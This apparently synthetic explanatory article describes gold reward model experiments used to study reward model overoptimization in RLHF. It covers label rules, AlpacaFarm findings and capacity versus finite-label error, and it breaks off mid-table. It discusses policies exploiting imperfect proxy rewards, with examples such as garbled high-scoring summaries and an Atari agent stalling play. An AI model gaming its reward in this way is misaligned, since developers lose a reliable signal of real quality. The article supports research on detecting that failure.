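# Synthetic gold reward models: which reward errors they reproduce and which they miss

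## What a gold reward model experiment is

A gold reward model experiment simulates what happens when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model. A reward model is a separate model that scores responses to prompts, usually after training on people's judgements. Developers often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, but those scores are never quite right, and optimising too hard for them can make the responses worse. It is difficult to measure how much worse and how soon, because nobody knows a response's true score. In the experiment, researchers therefore treat the scores of one large reward model, the gold reward model (or gold model), as the true reward. They train another reward model, the proxy reward model (or proxy), on labels that the gold model generated. Then they optimise a language model against the proxy and measure how the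 gold score changes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton presented the best-known version of the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the design, with a fixed gold model of 70 billion parameters supplying the preferences for much smaller proxies.

### Reward models and comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, each of which labels one of two responses to the same prompt as preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose this format in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and a response.

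To train it, researchers need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about the label. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the predicted chance that A wins is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. If the label is A, the penalty is 0.31. If the label is B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict the labels.

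The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves it at 73%, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

### Policies and how to optimise them

The policy is the language model whose responses are optimized to score highly on the proxy. Two methods of optimization are common.

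Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the comparisons come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

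Either way, researchers measure how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one with the KL divergence, in nats. For each response the optimised policy writes, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the response's probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the optimised policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the optimised policy never gives half of the initial policy's responses (counted by probability) and gives the rest twice as often, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

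*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n to calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 1.2 nats for best-of-8 to 5.2 for best-of-512. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, and developers often limit this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, which increases as the policy moves away from the initial one. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

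### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower the true score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with something irrelevant on which the third response happens to excel, and it scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks the two responses that anyone is likely to see, but it gives the highest score to the rare third response, which is the worst of the three.

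Best-of-n sampling on these numbers works out as follows.

| n | Chance of picking the bad response | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Up to n = 4, increasing n mostly filters out the mediocre second response, and quality rises. After that, it mostly makes the third response more likely to be selected, and quality falls below where it started. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who could see only the proxy column would continue to n = 100 and beyond.

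### Why the true score is hard to observe

With a real language model, people have to fill in the last column, and they have to do it again at every level of optimisation. The standard formula gives about 2,400 comparisons to estimate how often readers prefer one policy's responses to another's, to within two percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Measuring twenty points along one curve would therefore take 48,000. The entire dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released held 64,832 comparisons, and their training set alone took thousands of hours of labelling. Human judgments are also noisy. In that project, after careful instruction, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gao and colleagues cite the cost of labels as their reason for not using people, since the differences between policies are small and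 fitting a curve takes many measurements.

Stiennon and colleagues did pay labellers to produce one such curve. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked labellers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. A policy at a divergence of about 250 nats (the project's final policies were at 14 and 18) began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summary conveys the gist of the post, but nobody would choose it over the poster's own.

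Three years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had found a cheaper source of truth in settings where the true reward is known. They trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without showing them the score, using only comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. Some comparisons came from people. Others came from what the researchers called a synthetic oracle, a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward. Because the researchers had the true reward, they could check every agent against it.

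The check caught failures, including one in a variant where the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The labels in that test were synthetic and had no errors, so the failure came from what the reward model learned from them.

### The design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

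Unlike a game, a request for advice or a summary has no built-in score, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model to provide one. The model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train language models to follow instructions, where it had been trained on human comparisons. The experiment itself needed no further human judgments.

The initial policy writes pairs of responses to a prompt, and the gold model labels each pair by marking the response it scores higher. The researchers then train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels and optimise the policy against the proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. At each stage of optimisation, they also score the policy's responses with the gold model, but don't use those scores in the optimisation. As the policy moves further from its starting point, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises,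 peaks and, if the optimisation goes far enough, declines.

The paper's appendix includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model, so the gold score exposed the overoptimization. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The riddle's answer is a sponge, so preferring the pothole is a mistake, but the experiment counts it as an improvement because its gold score is higher. Gao and colleagues point out that a single question is noisy, and this one proves nothing about averages.

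### What the gold score leaves out

Leo Gao set out the possible sources of such mistakes in a forum discussion of the paper. A commenter had counted two levels of proxy between a real goal and a trained system, but Gao counted three in RLHF.

The first gap is between intent and data. Intent is what people want from a response, as distinct from what their labels or the gold model reward. A label can miss it because the labeller picks a response that only looks good. The paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The second gap is between the data and the reward model, which can fail to capture the labels it trained on. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by editing them. When the improved version was also shorter, other people preferred it 76% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only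 63 to 66% of the time (their paper reports both figures). The third gap is between the training and test distributions. A reward model becomes less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from, and optimisation produces such responses.

An identity shows which of these a gold reward model experiment can see. For any response, with all scores on a common scale,

proxy − intent = (proxy − gold) + (gold − intent)

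The equation holds for any gold model, since it only adds and subtracts the same number. Treating intent as a number is an idealisation, because people disagree and what they want may not reduce to a score. The rewards also have to be put on a common scale, and Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the initial policy's average reward is zero.

A developer cares about the left-hand side, the proxy's error relative to true quality, but the experiment measures only the first bracket, the difference between the proxy and gold scores. Suppose that in the three-response example the gold model also overrated the third response, scoring it at 0.60 against a true quality of 0.40 and a proxy score of 0.64. The proxy is wrong by 0.24, but the experiment would measure an error of only 0.04. The other 0.20 is shared error, a departure from intent that both models have in common and that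 therefore cancels when their scores are subtracted.

Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. In the forum post, Gao wrote that it "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the task of giving a system an objective that matches what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that results might not transfer to real settings if reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

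The shift from training to test distribution can affect both bracketed terms, which is not obvious from the identity. The gold model is also a trained network, so heavily optimised responses may be as far from its training data as they are from the proxy's. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which reports an experiment with a frozen gold evaluator, cautions that agreement with the original labels on a fixed set of stories does not establish reliable preferences on what a policy writes later.

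Human labels can also contain systematic errors. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up to the work of Christiano and colleagues, human feedback did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge than a synthetic oracle that reads the game score. One cause was that labellers, trying to be helpful, rewarded behaviour they thought would lead to points, which taught the reward model the wrong goal. Experiments that rely on such an oracle for labels don't contain this error.

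### Two claims to test

Researchers class such failures under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so far from the ordinary that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, whoever is using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as a teacher would by altering the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the link.

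Errors in the first bracket of the identity can have several causes. Stiennon and colleagues had already identified the main ones in their own reward model, which had limited capacity and saw only a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. Finite-label error comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as more are added. Capacity error remains even with unlimited comparisons, because the proxy is too small to represent the gold model. Extrapolation error occurs on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and optimisation makes such responses common.

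One claim about gold reward model experiments is that they capture only noise-like and capacity-limited error, meaning the random misjudgements of a proxy trained on too few labels and the crude judgements of one with too few parameters. Researchers can test this within the experiment by varying the number of labels and the size of the proxy and measuring the error that remains. The other claim is that the experiments miss systematic bias shared by the gold model and the proxy. Testing that requires a measure of what people wanted that is separate from the gold score.

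## Choosing the gold model and producing its labels

The gold model provides the scores that an experiment treats as the truth, and most researchers use a reward model already trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used an in-house one, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, but OpenAI never released it, so later researchers used public models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback (Dubois, Li and colleagues, *AlpacaFarm*, 2023), partly because it was about the size of OpenAI's. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same model in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, noting that earlier work had adopted it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann,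 Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used the model with under 10 billion parameters that ranked highest on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

A general-purpose chat model can also serve as the gold model when prompted to pick the better of two responses. Dubois and colleagues built their whole simulator this way, and Ackermann and colleagues repeated one of their tests with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of the gold reward model.

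The table lists six experiments, with sizes in millions (M) and billions (B) of parameters.

| Experiment | Gold model | Proxies | Comparisons | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, InstructGPT | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 family | 100,000, with 10% held out for testing | Higher gold score wins |
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 prompted annotators built on three OpenAI models | 7B, LLaMA | 10,000 | Annotator's choice, 25% flipped |
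| Coste and colleagues | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 7M, 44M and 1.3B, Pythia | 46,000 | Higher gold score wins, with or without 25% flipped |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 44M, Pythia | 10,000 to 80,000 | Higher gold score wins, with or without 25% flipped |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B, Skywork (GPT-4.1 Nano in one test) | Used with policies of 1B to 6.9B | Varied | Gold model's preference |
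| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 70B, Nemotron | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, Qwen3 | 600 to 300,000 | Higher gold score wins, or sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities |

The numbers of comparisons are hard to compare directly because the datasets spread them over very different numbers of prompts. Coste and colleagues generated one pair of responses for each of 46,000 prompts. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has more than six times as many comparisons but covers only 1,000 prompts, each with 600 responses sorted into 300 pairs. Training on the second dataset gives a proxy detailed information about how answers to the same question differ, but only for a small set of questions, about a third of which are about coding.

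The choice of gold model also determines what counts as quality. The AlpacaFarm gold model learned from human preferences, and the crowdworkers in that project picked the longer response 62% of the time and the response containing a list 69% of the time. The longer responses may often have been better, but if the gold model learned to reward length for its own sake, then in two of the six experiments added length counts as an improvement even when it adds nothing useful.

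A prompted gold model returns a choice without a score, so researchers report a win rate, which is how often the gold model prefers the policy's response to a fixed reference response. In the GPT-4.1 Nano test, the win rate was 30% before optimisation and 57% after PPO. The choice can also depend on the order of the responses. Dubois and colleagues found that their prompted annotators tended to favour whichever response came first, so they randomised the order. A prompted gold model may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither problem can occur with a reward model, because it scores each response separately.

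### Why the gold model is larger than the proxy

Gao and colleagues' gold model was 2,000 times the size of their smallest proxy and twice the size of their largest. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold model is about 17 to 117 times the size of the proxies. Coste and colleagues say that human preferences are too complex for a neural network of finite capacity to capture, and that a small proxy's difficulty in imitating a large gold model simulates this. Ackermann and colleagues imagine a very large "human" reward model, which a developer training a system like GPT-4 has to imitate with a proxy that is large but not large enough. The experiment reproduces this problem at a smaller scale.

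A model's size needn't indicate how complicated its preferences are, although the analogy assumes it does. The gold model learned from a limited set of human comparisons and may have learned a fairly simple function. If a 7B model scored responses mainly by length, a 44M model could copy it almost perfectly, despite being about 160 times smaller. The proxies of Coste and colleagues predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out labels, so they were certainly missing something, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they lacked parameters or clean labels.

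The experiment also assumes that a reward model falls short of human judgement in much the same way that a small network falls short of a large one, which seems doubtful. Someone judging a program can run it, someone judging a historical answer can look up the date, and the person who wrote the prompt knows what they meant by it. The 70B reward model has only the text, which the 0.6B proxy has too. The experiment can therefore reproduce errors the proxy makes because it reads a response less well than a larger network does, but not errors it makes because it lacks information the labeller had.

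AlpacaFarm partially tests whether a large gap in ability between the labeller and the proxy is enough to cause overoptimization. In one condition, a single GPT-4 prompt labelled the comparisons for a 7B proxy. Dubois and colleagues describe their labelling models as much more powerful than the models under study, yet they saw no overoptimization in this condition. They went only as far as best-of-1,024, a divergence of about 5.9 nats, so a decline might have appeared with further optimization. Still, the gap in ability wasn't enough to cause a decline in the range where human labels did.

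A different problem arises when the reward model is as capable as its labellers. Dubois and colleagues list this as a limitation, since developers building a state-of-the-art model have no stronger model to use. If the proxy were large enough to represent the gold model exactly, then with enough labels it would match the gold model on responses like those it trained on. Its measured error on such responses would be almost zero, however wrong the gold model was.

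With human labellers, extra ability in the proxy can even hurt. Labellers might regularly miss a certain kind of bug in code that a weak proxy can't spot either. A strong proxy may be able to spot it, but it is trained to predict labellers' choices, so it learns to score programs with the bug as highly as programs without it. Optimising a policy against that proxy then does nothing to discourage the bug. To simulate this, researchers would need a labeller weaker than the proxy and a separate, better judge to supply the truth. In the usual design, a single model stronger than the proxy is both labeller and judge.

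### Turning scores into labels

A rule turns the gold model's scores for two responses into a label. Gao and colleagues always preferred the higher-scoring response. This produces hard labels, so two responses scoring 1.01 and 1.00 get the same label as two scoring 5 and 1. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the scores, but the results were noisier.

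Human labels are much less consistent. Coste and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another 60% to 75% of the time. To imitate this, they made a second version of their dataset with 25% of the labels wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* instead samples labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. If the formula gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred, A is labeled as the preferred response with probability 73%. The researchers drew each label once and kept it throughout training, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the hard labels.

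The two kinds of noise affect different pairs. The table shows the chance that the response with the lower gold score is labeled as preferred.

| Difference in gold score | Hard labels | 25% flips | Bradley-Terry sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 12% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Flipping the gold model's labels at random corrupts easy comparisons as often as hard ones. Sampling labels from the model's preference probabilities mostly affects close calls, which is probably closer to how people make mistakes, although a tired labeller can misclick on any pair.

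One drawback of sampling labels is that the amount of noise depends on the units of the gold score. If every pair in the 2026 dataset had the same difference in score, a flip rate of 33.6% would correspond to a difference of 0.68. Multiplying all the gold scores by three would leave every hard label the same but reduce the flip rate to about 11%. The units are meaningful if the gold model learned from human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry rule, because its probabilities then estimate how often people would choose each response. However, those estimates may be inaccurate for a new policy's responses.

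If independent flips are a fair description of human disagreement, flipping 25% of labels is towards the noisy end of the range that Coste and colleagues cite. Two labellers who each flip a quarter of their labels independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. For them to agree on 75% of pairs, each would have to flip only about 15% of their labels. For 60% agreement, each would have to flip about 28%.

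### Hard labels and the proxy's confidence

Hard labels are free of random errors, but they discard the gold model's confidence. When the gold scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better response a 55% chance of winning, and the hard label still records a win. The proxy's training loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as it moves the two scores further apart, so only the pairs it orders wrongly limit the gap. This leaves the proxy miscalibrated. If it gives response A a 95% chance of winning, it is confident that the gold model scores A higher, but the two gold scores may still be close.

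Gao and colleagues corrected for this after running their experiments. They used held-out comparisons with soft labels, which record the gold model's probability that one response beats the other instead of a win or loss. They then found the rescaling of the proxy's scores that minimised the usual training penalty on those labels. Suppose the gold scores of two responses differ by 1, so the soft label is 73%, while the proxy's scores differ by 3, which implies 95%. Multiplying the proxy's scores by a third makes the two probabilities match. With thousands of pairs, no single multiplier fits them all, so the procedure chooses the one with the lowest overall penalty.

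Rescaling has no effect on best-of-n sampling, because the highest-scoring response is still the highest. Gao and colleagues think it probably doesn't affect their reinforcement learning either, since Adam, the algorithm that updates the policy's weights, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Nearly all of their runs also had no KL penalty. With a penalty, the scale matters because the policy trades reward against divergence. Dubois and colleagues settled on a penalty coefficient of 0.02 for proxies trained on human labels and 0.002 for proxies trained on simulated ones, and they give the scale of the scores as one reason for the difference.

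Recalibration puts the proxy and gold curves on a common scale, so researchers can read the vertical distance between them as the amount by which the proxy overestimates the reward. It does not change where the gold score peaks.

A single multiplier can't correct every distortion, though. Suppose three responses have gold scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and the labels compare every pair equally often, with 25% flipped. The response with the higher gold score then wins 75% of the time in every pair, even the near-tie. The proxy scores that best predict these labels put the middle response exactly halfway, 0.76 from each of the others. This preserves the order but loses the near-tie between the top two responses. With Bradley-Terry sampling, the near-tie would come out close to 50–50, and with enough labels the proxy could recover the true distances. A real proxy generalises across many prompts and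 responses, so it may pick up some of this information indirectly even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. Still, Bradley-Terry sampling preserves the most information about the gold scores, although its labels are the noisiest.

### AlpacaFarm: a labeller that agreed with people but behaved differently

Dubois and colleagues tested how much the choice of label rule affects the result by running the same training methods on human labels and on simulated ones. Their starting policy, a 7B LLaMA model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, wrote two responses to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test labelled the pairs, at a cost of $3,000, and simulated annotators labelled the same pairs.

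The simplest simulated annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness in its sampling. Dubois and colleagues compared its choices with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. A fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. When describing the design, they report 65% agreement for the GPT-4 prompt, but in their validation results they report 65% for a larger pool of annotators and 68% for one of the GPT-4 prompts. Whichever figure is right, GPT-4 matched the majority about as well as another person did.

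Optimising against the resulting proxies revealed the differences. People provided both the training labels and the evaluations in one condition, and the GPT-4 prompt provided both in another. As the proxy score increased, the win rate rose and then fell in the human condition, but it did not fall in the GPT-4 condition. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO in the GPT-4 simulation, whereas people preferred PPO, whose win rate was 55% against 51%. Someone relying on the simulation would have picked the wrong method and optimised for too long.

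Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. A proxy can easily learn from a labeller who always applies the same standard, but people are less consistent. So they assembled a pool of 13 annotators, five built on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The annotators differed in their instructions, worked examples and answer format. The researchers told one to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones, and they sampled all the answers with some randomness. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses, half of which matched the original label by chance. Coin tosses don't require a call to a model, so this also halved the cost, to $6 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for people.

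To measure consistency, they checked how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with its own majority | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 | No |
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

The pool with flips reproduced the rise and fall seen with human annotators. An appendix tests the flips and the pool separately using best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the win rate kept increasing with more samples for both the single GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13. Flipping some of the single prompt's labels seemed to be enough to produce a decline, though the decline was strongest with both the flips and the pool. Most of the effect therefore came from the flips, with a smaller contribution from the variety of annotators.

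Dubois and colleagues also tried different flip rates. Flipping 17.5% of the labels didn't produce overoptimization, while 25% and 35% did, and they settled on 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that worked. Their finding shows that random label errors can produce a curve like the human one. But because they chose the flip rate to give the simulated curve the right shape, the match is much weaker evidence that random errors produced the human curve. They claim only that variability is part of the explanation. Human labels might also have been hard for a 7B model to learn for other reasons, such as depending on facts it didn't know.

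Random errors aren't necessary for overoptimization either, since Gao and colleagues observed it with hard labels. This could be because most of their proxies were far smaller than 7B parameters, and because they took best-of-n sampling up to 60,000 samples, where AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024. Researchers can test the effects of a proxy's size and its number of labels by varying them directly.

AlpacaFarm works well for its stated purpose. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that do well in simulation also do well with people, and the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across eleven systems, or 0.94 counting only the systems they trained themselves. But when they had people judge policies trained on each kind of feedback, again by win rate against a fixed reference model, the policies trained on the more realistic labels did worse.

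| Policy | Win rate as judged by people |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on the pool with 25% flips | 43% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

Training on the labels that best reproduced human overoptimization did not improve the policy. Training on labels from the GPT-4 prompt, which had not reproduced the overoptimization at all, clearly improved it. So labels that are good for training a model can be bad for studying overoptimization, and vice versa.

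### Agreement, variance and bias

Agreement with people turned out to be a poor guide because an agreement rate counts disagreements without regard to where they fall. Two labellers might each pick the response that people want on 75% of pairs, with one making its mistakes at random and the other making them only on the quarter of pairs where the worse response sounds more confident. If we collect many labels from the first, its mistakes average out and a proxy can learn what people want, but a proxy trained on the second's labels learns to reward confidence, and collecting more labels strengthens that error.

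Statisticians call the first kind of error variance and the second bias, and flipped labels add only variance. If a source of labels prefers response A with probability p, flipping 25% of its labels makes A win with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. A response that won 90% of the time now wins 70% of the time, and one that won 40% of the time now wins 45%. The same response remains the more likely winner in every pair, but each label now carries at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a clean label. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 flipped comparisons therefore hold at most as much information as about 1,900 clean ones, and this loss is a form of finite-label error.

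Dubois and colleagues' measurements fit this. They estimated bias by comparing the majority vote of four simulated labels with the majority vote of four human ones, so that much of the random variation would cancel. The two majorities differed on 38% of pairs for the pool of 13 and on 35% for the pool with flips. Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore raised the variance from 0.26 to 0.43 but changed the bias little. The best GPT-4 prompts had a bias of about 33%. These figures overstate the true bias somewhat, because a second panel of four people would also have disagreed with the first on some pairs. Dubois and colleagues describe the bias as low, but the figures still suggest that simulated and human annotators differ in ways that averaging doesn't remove. An agreement rate of 65% doesn't show what those differences are.

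The simulated annotators shared some of people's preferences. They chose the longer response 64% of the time, compared with 62% for the crowdworkers, and the response with a list 63% of the time, compared with 69%. Dubois and colleagues consider this an advantage, since models trained in the simulator should develop the same habits as models trained on human feedback. But the simulation can't detect those habits as errors, because the win rate is judged by the same pool of annotators, without the label flips.

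The simulated annotators also had biases that people did not, such as favouring responses written by the same model that was doing the judging. This may partly explain why ChatGPT won 61% of its comparisons in the simulation but 53% with people. The PPO policy did worse in the simulation, winning 47% of its comparisons there and 55% with people. Dubois and colleagues don't regard the reversed ranking as a major mistake, and ChatGPT also had a length limit that may have lost it votes.

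None of the label rules in these experiments introduces a consistent human bias that the gold model lacks. Hard labels copy the gold model's preferences exactly, and both kinds of noise add errors that don't favour any type of response. To simulate biased labellers, researchers would have to bias the training labels deliberately, for instance by making the longer response win whenever two gold scores are close, and then score the policy with the unchanged gold model. The difference between the proxy and gold scores would then partly reflect a human-like bias that is in the labels but not in the gold model.

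## Training the proxy: limited labels and limited size

When a proxy falls short of the gold model, a developer can collect more comparisons or train a larger proxy. More comparisons reduce only the error caused by limited labels, so the choice depends on how much of the shortfall comes from the proxy's limited size.

Imagine the best proxy that a network of a given size could become, the one that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. For any response,

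proxy − gold = (proxy − best proxy of its size) + (best proxy of its size − gold)

Finite-label error is the gap between the trained proxy and the best proxy of its size, and capacity error is the gap between that best proxy and the gold model. Suppose the gold model rewards both clarity and sound reasoning, and the proxy is a small network that can learn to detect clear writing but not sound reasoning. After training on 500 comparisons, the proxy scores even clarity inaccurately, which is finite-label error. After a million, it scores clarity accurately, but its scores still don't reflect whether the reasoning is sound, which is capacity error.

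Nobody can train a proxy on unlimited comparisons, so researchers have to work out indirectly how much of its error comes from limited labels and how much from limited size. They do this by varying the number of labels and the size of the proxy and measuring how the total error changes.

### Separating the two errors

The simplest way to separate capacity error from finite-label error is to keep the proxy's size fixed and add comparisons. Capacity error is the error that would remain with unlimited comparisons, so the experimenter has to estimate it by extrapolation. Suppose a proxy misorders 30% of held-out pairs after training on 10,000 comparisons and 22.5% after 40,000. The table extrapolates from those two measurements, assuming in one column that finite-label error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of comparisons, and in the other that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

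| Comparisons | Error if shrinking as 1/M | Error if shrinking as 1/√M |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 160,000 | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 15% |

The same data therefore give a capacity error of 20% or 15%, depending on the assumed curve. A third measurement at 160,000 would help decide between the curves, but only if chance variation between training runs is well below two percentage points.

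To measure that variation, researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data, or with a new set of comparisons. New comparisons matter more for finite-label error, which depends on the sample used to train the proxy. But repetition only reveals the part of the error that differs between draws, and finite-label error can also be systematic. With few labels, every proxy might learn to reward length, because length is easy to pick up from a small sample. The proxies would then make the same mistake across draws, as they do with capacity error, but more labels would remove it.

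Varying the proxy's size with the labels fixed doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because larger pretrained networks usually also learn more from each labeled comparison. If a 3B proxy beats a 12M one at 90,000 comparisons, the small proxy may be unable to represent the gold model, or it may just need more labels. Repeating the experiment at several label counts can distinguish these explanations. If the gap closes as labels increase, the larger proxy was only learning faster, but if it levels off above zero, the smaller proxy lacks capacity.

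A control proxy as large as the gold model would also help, ideally one that starts from the same pretrained network. It could represent the gold model exactly, since the gold model is one possible setting of its weights. Any error it still made on familiar responses would therefore come from limited labels or incomplete training, not limited size. The usual design omits this control because its gold model is larger than every proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a gold model with more capability than the proxy as a requirement, which rules the control out. Its experiments use an 8B gold model for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model for proxies of 2.8 and 3 billion.

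The results also depend on which pairs the researchers use to measure error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as how often it orders two responses the way the true reward does, for a stated distribution of pairs. It warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead if the policy's own responses look different. Pairs from the initial policy are better for separating finite-label error from capacity error, because they resemble the training data and so keep extrapolation error out. The gold score after optimisation includes all three errors. Testing against the gold model's own ordering also helps. If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, even a perfect copy of the gold model agrees with only 75% of them, and an experimenter could mistake the 25% disagreement for capacity error.

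### The 2022 sweeps

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the proxy and the number of labels. To test size, they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each and optimised the same 1.2B policy against every one. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which scored close to chance.

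"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train it. For best-of-n sampling, it also trained proxies at every combination of size and label count. More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the trend was less regular than the one for size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger proxies' advantage at 90,000 comparisons could therefore come partly from faster learning as well as from greater capacity, and the sweep doesn't extend far enough to separate the two. Larger proxies didn't pass the threshold with much less data than small ones. That is surprising if they learn more from each comparison, and Gao and colleagues mention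 that some of OpenAI's other internal findings contradict this result.

One possible explanation for the threshold was that training needs a minimum number of updates, regardless of the data. An experiment tested this by training proxies with either four passes over 2,000 comparisons or one pass over 8,000, which take the same number of updates. The table gives the validation loss (the average penalty on held-out labels) for proxies of all sizes together. It also converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the proxy gave to the correct label.

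| Training data | Validation loss | Typical probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 50.4% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 50.5% |
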